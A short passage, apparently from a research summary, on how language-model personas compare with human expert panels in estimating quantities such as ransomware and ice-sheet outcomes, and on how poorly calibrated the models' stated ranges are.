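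Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts, two about cyberattacks and one about melting ice sheets. The models agreed with the experts on most questions. They diverged most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it, and got estimates that matched. They found the ambiguity in hours, which would be hard to do with a human panel that had already disbanded. But a researcher who rewords questions only when the answers disagree will overstate how closely the models match the experts.

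Five personas also share one model and its training, so they don't count as five independent experts.

The stated ranges are the weakest part. They contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would have to be 1.3 to 3.2 times as wide to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Murray and colleagues, who are also exploring language models as estimators, need intervals for every quantity in their simulation. Using these ranges without widening them would make a forecast of damage look far more certain than it was.
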